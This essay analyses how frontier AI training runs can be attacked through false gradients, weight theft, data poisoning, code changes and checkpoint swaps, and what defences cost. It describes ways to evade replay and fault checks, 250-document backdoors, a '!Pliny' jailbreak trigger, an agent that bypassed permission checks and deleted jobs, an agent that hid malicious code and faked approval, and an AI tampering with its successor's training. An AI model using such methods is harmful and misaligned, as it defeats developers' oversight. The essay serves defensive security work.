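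Replay is much cheaper because it recomputes only a sample. Clean machines repeat a random fraction q of the replica-steps (one replica's work on one step) and compare each result with the gradient that the replica sent. The cost is about q. An attacker who corrupts k replica-steps escapes only if the sample misses every one of them, so the chance of catching the attack is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q at 1 percent, which costs $4.7 million, the chance of catching the attack is 63 percent if it corrupts 100 steps and 99 percent if it corrupts 500. One replica takes six hours to do 500 steps. The slow attack that a median fails to stop needs thousands of corrupted steps. If the attacker corrupts 6,400, even a q of 0.1 percent, which costs about $470,000, gives a 99.8 percent chance of detection. But the sample would very probably miss a single enormous gradient.

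One practical design would add a 65th replica on clean machines. It would apply the same updates as the others and so always have the current weights without loading a checkpoint. After each step's gradients had gone out, it would recompute the share of one replica chosen at random. The extra machines would add 1/64 to the cost of the run, or $7.3 million, and the checks would have a 99 percent chance of catching an attack that lasted 300 steps.

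Replay only works if an honest replica always produces the same answer. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) made training at ByteDance repeatable bit for bit by fixing the random seeds, the order of communication and how each chip does arithmetic. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01 percent and cut debugging time by 70 percent.

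However, Zheng and colleagues found that changing the network layout altered the results, and that moving a job from 64 to 128 GPUs changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did. The audit machines therefore need the same arrangement as an ordinary replica. If the results matched only approximately, the developer would have to allow a margin of error, and an attacker could hide small changes within it.

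The audit also has to examine the gradient that went into the average, because a subverted replica could report a fingerprint of its true gradient and then send a false one. When nodes exchange slices, the receiving nodes can record the fingerprints themselves. The audit machines also need separate software images and credentials. Otherwise, an attacker who got in through the cluster's management system might control them too.

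Replay finds a false gradient only after the gradient has changed the model, so the developer also needs a clean checkpoint to return to. Wan and colleagues can save a checkpoint at every step with less than 0.9 percent overhead by keeping copies in the memory and local disks of the training machines. Keeping a long history takes more space, and hourly checkpoints for one week of the example run would fill about 2,400 TB.

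Logging the length of each replica's gradient takes only about 51 megabytes for 64 replicas over 200,000 steps, and nodes that already exchange slices can compute the lengths in milliseconds. Wan and colleagues' system flags a fivefold jump in the length of the averaged gradient. Under the simplified assumptions of the earlier table on gradient lengths, one replica could send a gradient about 310 times the ordinary length without causing such a jump, and the update would point 79° away from the honest direction. If the developer applied the same fivefold limit to each replica separately, the worst undetected gradient would turn the update by less than 5°.

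The cluster could also shrink any gradient that exceeds the limit before averaging it, which wouldn't slow learning as long as uncorrupted gradients stay below the limit. This removes most of the danger from oversized gradients for a tiny fraction of what the median costs, but it doesn't detect small changes. When Zheng and colleagues altered a tenth of the values in a training run by 1 or 10 percent, the loss at first differed from a clean run's by less than 5 percent, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

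### What developers already pay to catch faulty chips

Some of the tools for these checks already exist, because large developers have to deal with silent data corruption. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ByteDance runs during training, which relies on arithmetic checks that take little compute. When a GPU multiplies two matrices A and B, for example, the row sums of the product must equal A multiplied by the row sums of B. If the two differ by more than rounding would explain, the system repeats the suspicious part of the calculation, preferably while the GPU would otherwise be idle.

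This slowed jobs on about 10,000 GPUs by 0.86 percent, which would cost the example run about $4 million. Over 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. After its deployment, other methods found only one more incident.

Other systems add about the same overhead or somewhat more. Altenbernd and colleagues check for harmful updates, which slows training by roughly 1 percent, and repeat the latest step when they find one. Xia and colleagues found that errors in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly each word attends to the others, barely disturbed the loss at first but changed the final model most. Their system computes those values twice and monitors the rest, which adds 1.65 to 6.76 percent overhead on models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer.

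All these systems assume that faults are accidental. An attacker who controls a node's software can switch the checks off, report that they passed, or let the calculation finish correctly and then change the gradient. Repeating a calculation on the same node doesn't help, because the attacker controls both results. The checks could still catch a subverted chip in a node whose software was intact.

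Scheduled hardware tests fail too, because a subverted node can compute correctly during them. Meta (2025) tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance, and covers it within days using shorter tests that run alongside normal work. Such tests miss many faulty chips even without an attacker. Lei and colleagues say offline diagnostic tools find about 70 percent of faulty GPUs, while Zheng and colleagues say synthetic tests miss more than 60 percent.

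As a last resort for an unexplained fault, Wan and colleagues rerun the job on smaller groups of machines and see which groups fail. They group the machines in two different ways, and the faulty machine is the one in a failing group both times. This finds a machine with a faulty chip if the error recurs, but an attacker could recognise the rerun because it uses a model with fewer layers.

The most useful method against an attacker is one Zheng and colleagues use after something has gone wrong. They split the replicas in half, give both halves the same data and compare fingerprints of the results, which makes those steps take 3 percent longer. As a security check, it would have to run at random times without warning. A node can't tell from its own batch whether another replica has received the same one. The developer could therefore give one pair of replicas the same batch at every step and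 have other nodes compare the two gradients. That would waste 1/64 of the cluster's work and check two replicas each time, without any extra machines. It would fail if the attacker controlled both replicas or the system that assigns batches.

| Check | Reported cost | Would it catch an attacker who controls the node? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled hardware tests (Meta) | Mostly maintenance time | No, because the node can compute correctly during a test |
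| Arithmetic checks on the training node (Lei and colleagues) | 0.86% | Only if the attacker controls a chip but not the software |
| Repeated calculations on the same node (Xia and colleagues) | 1.65–6.76%, including monitoring | Only if the attacker controls a chip but not the software |
| Alarms based on the size of updates (Altenbernd and colleagues) | About 1% | Only if the attack is crude |
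| Same data on two sets of machines (Zheng and colleagues) | 3% while it runs | Yes, if it comes without warning and other nodes compare the results |

Any check that catches attackers will also catch faulty chips, which will be far more common. At the rate Lei and colleagues observed, the example run would have about 80 incidents of silent data corruption, or one every 30 hours. Engineers who mistake an attacker's false gradient for another such incident will probably remove the node and test its hardware, which interrupts the attack but could destroy the evidence. If the hardware passes, they may return the node to the cluster with the attacker's software still on it.

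Reinstalling the software and firmware of every removed node would reduce that risk, and would cost little with about 80 nodes removed in 100 days. It could also help to distinguish an attack from a hardware defect. Lei and colleagues traced every fault they detected to a permanent defect in a particular GPU, which new software wouldn't fix. If the errors stop after a reinstallation, the developer therefore has some reason to suspect an attacker. This evidence is limited because a defective GPU could also go a long time without an error. The rarest faults that Zheng and colleagues measured appeared in about one replay in 100 million.

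## What the same attacker could do more easily

Besides sending false gradients, an attacker who controls a node might copy the model out of the cluster, add harmful examples to the training data, or alter the code and checkpoints that every other node loads. Some of these attacks require less access than corrupting gradients does, and an attacker can poison public training data without controlling a node.

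### Stealing the weights

Weight exfiltration means copying a model's parameters out of the cluster without permission. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why thieves would want them. Producing the weights takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and expertise, but a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of its layers), which the thief might infer from the weights. The stolen copy runs without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne expect criminals to steal models rather than tamper with them, because a stolen copy is worth money.

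Whether one node is enough to steal the model depends on how the developer has sharded it. If each node keeps a fixed slice, an attacker who subverts one node gets only one of 128 slices, which is useless by itself. An attacker who subverted nodes at random would need several hundred to collect every slice.

An attacker can collect slices more easily if they move between nodes. The example run restarts about every 40 minutes. If the job scheduler assigned slices at random each time, a single node would receive all 128 after about 700 restarts, or 19 days. The assembled model would combine slices from different training steps, but the mismatch would matter less near the end of the run, when weights usually change slowly. A developer can prevent this at almost no cost by giving each node its previous slice after a restart.

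Other nodes handle the whole model. Under third-level ZeRO, every layer passes through every node at each step. A node normally discards each layer after using it, but the attacker can save a copy to the node's disk. Nodes that run the model to test it also need all of it, as do nodes that generate answers during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks. One node with eight accelerators can hold the full 2 TB if each has 288 GB of memory, as some recent Nvidia chips do. An attacker with a shared token for the checkpoint store can copy the model from there instead.

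The thief then has to get the weights out. The table shows how long that would take at different outbound speeds. The 4-bit column is for a thief who first rounds each weight from 16 bits to 4, which usually makes a model only somewhat worse.

| Outbound speed | One slice (15.6 GB) | 4-bit weights (0.5 TB) | Full weights (2 TB) | Full checkpoint (14 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 16 seconds | 8 minutes | 33 minutes | 3.9 hours |
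| 10 MB/s | 26 minutes | 14 hours | 2.3 days | 16 days |
| 100 KB/s | 43 hours | 58 days | 231 days | 4.4 years |

At 1 GB/s, a thief could copy the whole model before anyone read the first alert. At 100 KB/s, copying the full weights takes more than twice as long as the training run. The thief also can't start copying the final weights until training ends, and by then the developer may have wiped the node. Copying takes less time if the thief first compresses the weights, as the 4-bit column shows. A developer who sets a bandwidth limit by dividing the size of the weights by an acceptable number of days should therefore use the compressed size.

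### The ways in and the levels of defence

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. They range from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery, wiretaps and an armed break-in. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government specialists, and scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. The classes run from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, that describes the protection needed to stop it.

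Someone who already controls a node has done much of the work of stealing the weights. The remaining methods on RAND's list are mostly mundane, such as using one set of permissions to gain broader ones or finding a second copy of the weights in a less protected place. RAND's experts broadly agreed about what ordinary attackers can do, and they agreed that insiders are a serious risk, but they disagreed about what states can do.

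The scores date from 2024 and may now be too low, since AI models have become much better at hacking. Anthropic held its Mythos 5 model back from general release because tests showed a large jump in offensive ability, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's latest risk assessment. An attacker with such a model might get from one node to the checkpoint store faster than RAND's experts assumed.

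RAND left data poisoning out of its list because it rarely helps a thief. RAND's security levels therefore measure protection against theft, and a developer could reach a high level and still be exposed to false gradients.

### Egress limits and weight enclaves

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected part of the cluster per unit of time. This helps protect model weights because they are far larger than almost anything else that legitimately needs to leave. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits of this kind and calls them more experimental than the company's other new controls. Anthropic hoped to lower the limits until a thief who had otherwise compromised its systems would still struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. To set the limits, its engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why, which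 also improved their ability to detect intrusions.

Anthropic didn't publish the rate its egress limits allow. Its February 2026 risk report lists these limits first among ten notable controls on weight security, and according to rud.is, the August report also includes them among its ten. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of those ten controls without saying which, so outsiders can't tell how complete the limits are.

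Several of the other nine controls would do little against a subverted node. Two-party approval applies to employees who ask for access to the weights, but a training node has to load its weights automatically after every restart. Anthropic also rejects privileged requests from outside approved network locations, but a subverted node is already inside one. The company's program allowlist covers employees' devices. Egress limits, network separation and central monitoring are more useful because they still work after the attacker is inside.

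Anthropic designed these protections to stop most non-state attackers. They don't cover state programs that specifically target the company, or insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights. An attacker able to subvert a node's firmware would probably belong to one of those two groups. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the most dangerous future models will probably call for security roughly at RAND's SL4 across the industry, but it doesn't commit the company to reaching that level alone.

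*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft written with security staff from AI companies, goes much further. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Every machine with direct access to the weights would sit in a "weight enclave" inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Hardware would cap the enclave's outbound traffic, so an attacker who took over the software couldn't raise the limit. Anything too large for the cap would have to leave on encrypted drives. Only tested and signed code would run in the enclave.

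The cap has to apply to the enclave as a whole. If each of the 8,192 nodes in the example run could send 100 KB/s, an attacker who controlled them all could send 819 MB/s and remove the weights in 41 minutes. A pure training cluster may need to send out little more than logs, so it can operate under a tight cap. A cluster that serves users is harder to cap tightly, because a model that produced a million tokens a second at four bytes each would need 4 MB/s, enough to remove 2 TB in about six days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, which would allow a lower cap.

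Network limits don't stop someone from walking out with a drive, and a drive smaller than a phone can hold 2 TB. The SL5 draft therefore also requires guarded rooms, with two people present for sensitive work.

Full isolation is still some way off. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had prototyped its main workflows under network isolation, largely to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it hadn't focused on the physical security they would need.

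An egress limit does not stop corruption, because false gradients never leave the cluster. Encrypting the traffic between accelerators, which the SL5 draft also requires, would stop an eavesdropper but not a node that legitimately takes part in the averaging and holds the keys. The rule that only signed code may run is more relevant to gradient integrity, since it makes a node harder to subvert. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current accelerators fall short of what they want. On one recent Nvidia generation, for example, memory protection and code checks rely on the host's processor.

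Egress limits also conflict with training across several sites. Suppose the developer puts 32 replicas at each of two sites. Each site can add up its own gradients, but it must then send the 2 TB sum to the other site at every step, which takes about 46 GB/s. At the same precision, a gradient is as large as the weights, so a link fast enough to exchange gradients at every step could also send out the entire model in 43 seconds. Even if the sites exchanged gradients only once a day, they would need 23 MB/s, which is enough to copy out the weights in a day.

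Heavy compression eases the conflict, because gradients usually tolerate more of it than weights do. The developer could also allow fast traffic only to the other site, over an encrypted link. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that such a link would withstand an attack by a leading state, so their draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. They speculate about a form of reinforcement learning in which couriers would carry gradients between sites every day.

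### Poisoning the data

Data poisoning doesn't need a fast connection in either direction. Banerjee and Aarne cite the best-known result, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025), which found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed hardly changed even though the larger models trained on far more text, which made the poison a much smaller share of their data.

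The main experiments used a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The model's ordinary answers were largely unaffected. A saboteur could use such a backdoor to make a product fail on command, but it wouldn't make the model leak secrets, write insecure code or otherwise work for the attacker. The model in the example run is also about 77 times larger than the largest one tested. The trend suggests that a trillion-parameter model wouldn't be safe merely because of its size, but nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to backdoor one.

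An attacker can write 250 documents without access to the cluster. Developers take much of their pretraining data from public websites and code repositories, so anyone can publish poisoned text and hope it ends up in a training set. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this to DeepSeek's R1 model by placing text in public code repositories. Banerjee described a similar, apparently accidental case in an earlier essay. The social network X contained so many of Pliny's prompts for bypassing safeguards that xAI's Grok 4, trained on posts from X, dropped its safeguards when a user typed "!Pliny".

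Publishing a lot of text doesn't guarantee that it will change a model. Banerjee also looked at Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites with millions of articles apparently written for AI companies' web crawlers. He found no good evidence that the articles had changed any model through its training data. Chatbots that repeated the network's claims had mostly found them by searching the web on topics with little reliable material. An outside attacker can't see the developer's filters or know whether a document survived them, and later training may remove any effect.

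An attacker who poisons the data for post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, avoids much of that uncertainty. The datasets are smaller and mostly private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect the attacker to need inside access. But they think such attacks may succeed more often, because an insider can study the filters first. They also suspect that developers check this data less carefully than text from the internet.

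Inside access may extend well beyond a lab's own staff. rud.is reports that about 50,000 people worked on human feedback for Anthropic through outside vendors between May 2025 and April 2026, and that only the vendors had vetted them. In April 2026, contractors at such vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that gave them about two weeks of access to unreleased models. They never reached the weights, and there is no sign that they poisoned anything. But applying for a job with a vendor is much easier than subverting a server in a guarded data centre.

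A filter that looks for suspicious triggers may miss well-disguised poison. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless-looking facts that matched Hitler's biography. No single fact identified Hitler, but the model took on a Hitler-like persona. In another experiment, a model told to like owls generated sequences of plain numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also began to prefer owls. That effect occurs only when both models share the same base model.

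The owl result matters for an attacker who controls a node, because developers train on text that their own models generate. If the node runs one of those models, the attacker could change the model's instructions, and the output would go into the next training set. Every gradient computed from that set would be correct, so replay would find no errors, because it checks the arithmetic and not whether the data can be trusted.

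Banerjee proposes a check that would be hard to evade with poisoned data. A developer with a reliable record of the training data could run all of it through the finished model and look for misbehaviour, since text containing the trigger would set off the backdoor. Running text through a model takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it, so checking everything would cost roughly $157 million in the example run. Checking a sample would cost less but could easily miss 250 poisoned documents. The check would also fail against an attacker who used false gradients or swapped batches in a subverted node's memory, because the trigger might never appear in the stored data.

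### Testing the case for putting data poisoning first

Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned pretraining and post-training data as the main ways to compromise a model's integrity. They give most other routes lower priority because they consider tampering with the weights fairly easy to detect. In their examples, anyone inspecting the weights can see that an attacker has set some to zero, and a developer who compares the loss with values from earlier checkpoints can see the sharp jump caused by adding random noise.

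Both examples involve an abrupt change to weights that training had already produced. False gradients pass through the optimizer like any others and can change the model a little at each of thousands of steps, so no checkpoint looks very different from the one before it. If the attack starts early, the developer also has no clean loss curve for comparison, because the recorded losses come from a run already under attack.

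A small effect would be hard to see even with a good forecast of the loss. One replica that always reverses its gradient wastes about 3 percent of the example run's work. Under the usual scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of training, that would raise the final loss by well under 1 percent. A backdoor might not raise it at all, and in the earlier case of a faulty machine, the loss curve looked normal despite real corruption.

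Having a useful record also doesn't mean that anyone will study it. Banerjee concedes that developers may be moving so fast that they skip these checks.

So ease of detection is a good reason to worry less about crude tampering, but not about subtle gradient corruption. The ranking still looks right, because data poisoning needs much less access. An attacker can try it from outside, can use ordinary text instead of calculating gradients for a changing model, and doesn't have to keep a subverted node in the cluster for days or weeks. But the ranking also depends on the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attack a model's integrity, and expect terrorist groups, with less money and skill, to be limited to crude poisoning of public data. A state that already controlled a node might choose to corrupt gradients precisely because data audits wouldn't catch this.

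### Changing the training code

All the nodes run the same training code, so a single change reaches all 64 replicas. An attacker could alter how the data loader selects text, how the optimizer updates the weights, or how the nodes average their gradients. Any of these changes would give the attacker far more influence than one replica's 1/64 share, and would defeat most of the defences against false gradients. A median can't reject a false value that every replica sends. Replay also fails if the audit machines run the altered code, because they reproduce the same wrong result.

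The best-known case of sabotage inside an AI company took place at ByteDance in 2024. That October, the company confirmed that an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project, and that it had dismissed the intern in August. It said the interference hadn't affected its commercial products or its large language models. Online reports had put the damage at 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance called a serious exaggeration.

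How the intern did it is less certain. Chinese media reported that the intern used a flaw in software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, to plant code in shared model files. An anonymous post alleged that the sabotage lasted about two months. It said the intern altered the team's training software, killed colleagues' running jobs at random, and attended the meetings where they tried to work out what was wrong. ByteDance confirmed none of those details. Chinese media later reported that the company was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

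The confirmed facts show that a junior employee with ordinary access disrupted model training, apparently without needing to subvert hardware or calculate a gradient. If the allegations about the debugging meetings are true, they also show how an insider can adjust an attack as colleagues get closer to the cause. But the case is evidence only of disruption, since neither the company nor the media reported that the intern had planted a backdoor in a finished model.

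In a well-run cluster, nodes can read the code but not change it, so an attacker who controls a node would still need an engineer's credentials or control of the system that builds and distributes the software to carry out this attack. Anthropic requires engineers to cryptographically sign changes to its most sensitive repositories, and it requires extra review for some of them. A signature proves whose key approved a change, but the change could still be harmful or the key stolen.

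Code review by a second person fails if the attacker controls both accounts. rud.is describes a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI agents had internet access and reduced safeguards. One agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for a public software project, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved it. A training cluster depends on many such projects, so an attacker may be able to reach its code without entering the company.

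Monitoring inside a company can also have large gaps. In another incident that rud.is reports, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a highly sensitive cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No automated system was monitoring any of the agents. Anthropic learned about them because the jobs disappeared, and it believes the deletion was a mistake. A small change to a training script would not have been so obvious.

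### Swapping a checkpoint

An attacker who can write to the checkpoint store can replace the model directly. The next time the run restarts, usually within an hour, every replica loads the altered file. All 64 copies then match, so comparing them does not reveal the change.

Making a useful replacement is harder than putting it in place. To plant a backdoor, the attacker needs the current weights and either enough computing power to fine-tune a trillion-parameter model or a very precise way to edit it. A swap early in training gives honest gradients a long time to weaken the change, as happened when Ersoy and colleagues inserted a backdoor all at once and then ran safety training. A swap at the end avoids this. Banerjee and Aarne are especially concerned about an attacker who trains a poisoned version separately and substitutes it for the finished model, which would bypass every check on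 the original data.

Their proposed defence is to sign checkpoints. The machine that saves a checkpoint computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. A machine that loads the file recomputes the hash and verifies the signature. If anyone has altered or replaced the file, the hashes won't match. In the example run, each of the 8,192 nodes would hash 1.7 GB of a 14 TB checkpoint, which takes a few seconds at most and needn't interrupt training.

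An old checkpoint still has a valid signature, so the signed record must include the step number to keep an attacker from moving the run backwards unnoticed. The key must also stay out of reach of the training nodes, because a subverted node with the key could alter its slice and then sign it. In the example run, 64 nodes hold identical copies of each slice, so the developer could require nodes in several replicas to report the same hash before a separate machine signs it.

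Signing can't detect corruption from before the checkpoint was saved. If false gradients have already changed the weights, every replica holds the same corrupted model, the hashes agree, and the developer signs it. Banerjee wants developers to keep a signed history of how they trained each model and on what data, and to check the deployed weights regularly against a reference hash. These measures would catch a swap at any stage, but the history would record a false gradient as an ordinary part of training.

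Some of this work has begun. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs really came from a specified set of weights, and that it had started signing all its internal token traffic, the text passing into and out of its models. It said the signatures had already exposed one rare, harmless fault. These measures protect the model after training, when an attacker can no longer tamper with gradients but can still steal or swap the weights.

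### The routes compared

The ratings below are rough judgements for a frontier developer with ordinary good security but no special protection for gradients.

| Route | Access needed | Skill | Chance of detection | What the attacker ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | A node that sees the whole model, or a credential for the checkpoint store, plus a way to get the data out | Moderate; high where egress limits are tight | High with a tight egress limit; otherwise low | A copy of the model without safeguards |
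| Poisoning public data | None | Low | Low, but the attacker can't be sure the data gets used | Possibly a simple backdoor |
| Poisoning post-training data | An insider, a vendor's worker or write access to the dataset | Moderate; high if disguised | Moderate for obvious triggers; low for disguised ones | A more reliable backdoor |
| Changing the training code | An engineer's credentials, the build system or an outside software project | Moderate | Moderate, because the change stays in the code for reviewers to find | Influence over every replica |
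| Swapping a checkpoint | Write access to the checkpoint store and a modified copy of the model | Low for sabotage; high for a backdoor | High with signed checkpoints; low for a subtle change without them | A model altered all at once |
| Sending false gradients | One subverted node, for days or weeks if the attack is subtle | Low for sabotage; high for a backdoor | High for crude attacks; low for subtle ones without replay | A slightly worse model or possibly a simple backdoor, neither yet shown at frontier scale |

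## Deciding for a cluster that one developer controls

A developer that owns its whole cluster has no untrusted partners, so it faces deliberate false gradients only if someone breaks in or an insider turns against it. The case against paying to prevent them has four premises:

1. A subverted node offers easier attacks than sending false gradients.
2. Those easier attacks give the attacker what it wants.
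3. Money and effort spent on stopping them remove more risk.
4. They will stay easier.

If all four were true of every attacker, the developer should ignore gradients until it had dealt with everything else. They are largely true of a criminal who wants to sell the model, but less true of a state that wants to hold back a rival. They also don't rule out defences that cost almost nothing.

### Easier attacks from the same node

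Most attackers who control a node have easier options than computing a false gradient. They might need only one more credential to get into the checkpoint store, and swapping training text takes less skill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), which examines clusters that one company owns and uses only for training, identifies another target, the management plane. This is the set of systems that start nodes, update their firmware and assign their jobs. An attacker who takes it over can spread across the cluster and change the code on every node, so they don't need to work through one replica's gradient.

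Outsiders can't easily judge how hard this would be at a particular company. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found security at frontier labs had improved somewhat over the previous year but was still far too weak to withstand an attack by a state. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

Some attackers can't get beyond the node. Someone who tampered with a network card before delivery might control a node without having any credentials. If that node holds only one slice of the weights and has no outside connection, the attacker can do little except stall the run, swap batches or send false gradients. A state that reached the node through an unpublished software flaw may also prefer a harder attack if it is less likely to reveal the flaw. Banerjee and Aarne point out that even states have a limited supply of these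 flaws and don't like to waste them.

### Attackers who don't want a copy

A thief can't use false gradients to get the weights. Stealing a copy of the weights doesn't achieve a saboteur's aim, because it leaves the developer's own model intact.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that states will sabotage one another's most ambitious AI projects. If one state came close to building AI far beyond human ability, its rivals would fear that it would dominate them or lose control of the AI, so they would try to disable the project first. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. According to the paper, states would start with spying and covert sabotage, and move on to open cyberattacks and perhaps missiles only if those failed. Its list of possible cyberattacks includes corrupting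 gradients, poisoning data and disrupting the software that handles faulty GPUs. Training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which would give the attacker cover.

Stealing the weights could serve some of the same states. Hendrycks and colleagues put theft and covertly degraded training on the same rung of their escalation ladder. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that theft could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind. Someone who apparently worked on the Hendrycks paper replied under their essay that theft is arguably a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. But a stolen copy is much less useful to a state that lacks the chips to run it, and it doesn't help a state that fears its rival will lose control of the original.

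Critics of MAIM mostly doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Wildeford and Delaney note that nobody has agreed which AI projects would justify an attack, that the attack might fail, and that the victim might retaliate. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* notes that using force against AI projects assumes states can monitor progress and interrupt it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also doubts that states could see enough of a rival's work.

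Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that early, limited sabotage would show a rival how seriously other states took its project, and that military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres. The second point matters more to a developer. Secret gradient corruption is a poor warning because the victim may never notice it, but a state could still use it to weaken a rival's model. The developer would then suffer the damage whether or not MAIM works as a deterrent.

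Gradient corruption is a weak form of sabotage, however, if the attacker has only one replica and sends gradients of ordinary length. In the example run, reversing one replica's gradient for all 100 days wastes about 3 percent of the work. That sets the developer back by three days, and few states would risk a confrontation for so short a delay. The attacker could do more damage with longer gradients, but a limit on length would stop most of the extra damage and takes little compute. Banerjee and Aarne consider it quite plausible that an attacker would instead slow a rival down by introducing bugs or inefficiencies into the training infrastructure. Such a bug could affect every replica at once.

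The attacker might also be an AI model working inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a model whose goals differ from its developer's could tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. They think current models probably can't do this. An AI agent that writes training code or prepares data would have little reason to use false gradients, because it could affect every replica through its ordinary work.

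So theft is often a poor substitute for sabotage, but a saboteur may be able to tamper with the model's data or code instead. False gradients are most attractive to an attacker who wants a hidden change in the model and can't reach either.

### Spending on nodes or on gradients

The $4.7 million that a 1 percent slowdown costs the example run is training time on machines the developer has already bought or rented, so the security team couldn't otherwise spend it. The developer can't trade a day of training for an experienced security engineer, and hiring one may take longer than the run itself. Researchers also tolerate only so much security work. Banerjee and Aarne say that many protective measures reduce productivity enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Replay needs accelerators but hardly interrupts researchers, so it competes less with other security work than one would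 expect from its price. But building it takes time from the few engineers who understand the training software.

Keeping attackers off the nodes protects gradients and everything else a node can reach. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) shows why such shared protection is valuable. In its model, an attacker must complete a series of steps to reach a target, and spending x on a step cuts the attacker's chance of completing it to e^(−x). The attacker picks the path most likely to succeed.

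Suppose an attacker must first take over a node and can then steal, poison or send false gradients, each of which takes one more step. The developer has three units to spend:

- If it spends all three on gradients, the attacker steals or poisons instead, and the chance of success stays at 100 percent.
- If it spends one unit on each of the three final steps, the chance falls to e^(−1), or 37 percent.
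- If it spends all three on keeping the attacker off the node, the chance falls to e^(−3), or 5 percent.

This is a strong argument for securing nodes first. But in the formula, each extra unit of spending always cuts the risk by the same proportion, while real security measures eventually bring smaller returns. Some attacks, such as poisoning public data from outside, also avoid the shared step. Once the developer has done the obvious work to secure its nodes, a cheap check on gradients may remove more risk than another layer of node security.

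### How attackers change routes

When a defence makes one attack harder, the attacker may switch to another that serves the same goal. This is called displacement. The costs below are made up, in millions of dollars, and a dash means the attack doesn't serve the goal.

| Attack | Get a copy of the model | Plant a backdoor | Make the model slightly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | 4 | – | – |
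| Poisoning the data | – | 2 | 12 |
| Changing the training code | – | 6 | 5 |
| Sending false gradients | – | 9 | 8 |

Suppose each defence adds $20 million to the cost of the attack it addresses. The next table shows the attacker's cheapest remaining option.

| Defences | Get a copy | Plant a backdoor | Make the model slightly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 (theft) | 2 (data) | 5 (code) |
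| Replay | 4 (theft) | 2 (data) | 5 (code) |
| Egress limits | 24 (theft) | 2 (data) | 5 (code) |
| Data screening and code signing | 4 (theft) | 9 (gradients) | 8 (gradients) |
| Data screening, code signing and replay | 4 (theft) | 22 (data) | 25 (code) |

Replay by itself achieves nothing here, even though it more than triples the cost of sending false gradients. Once data screening and code signing are in place, adding the same replay system raises the cost of planting a backdoor from $9 million to $22 million. If the backdoor is worth $15 million to the attacker, all three defenses together deter the attack, but data screening and code signing alone do not.

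Real attackers can't choose from every possible attack. One may have a corrupt supplier but no way to reach the code, and another may know a lot about data poisoning and nothing about optimizers. Some would give up if a defence blocked their preferred attack, so a defence rarely diverts every attacker to another method.

### Whether the other attacks will stay easier

Theft will probably become harder before sabotage does, because egress limits work even when the attacker controls a node. Strict egress limits make sabotage relatively more attractive to a state that wants to close the gap with a rival and would accept either a stolen copy or a weaker competitor. An ordinary thief who can't get the weights out has no reason to turn to false gradients. Isolation also protects less against sabotage than against theft, because training needs a great deal of outside text and a developer therefore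 can't restrict incoming data as tightly as outgoing data.

Data screening needs more improvement. Banerjee and Aarne estimate how much poisoned data an attacker would need if filters removed 99.9 percent of it. The 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor in earlier experiments would become 250,000, or about 287 million tokens. That would be only 0.0003 percent of the 100 trillion tokens they assume for a large model, and an attacker could generate it with AI. The calculation also assumes that filters never discard good text by mistake.

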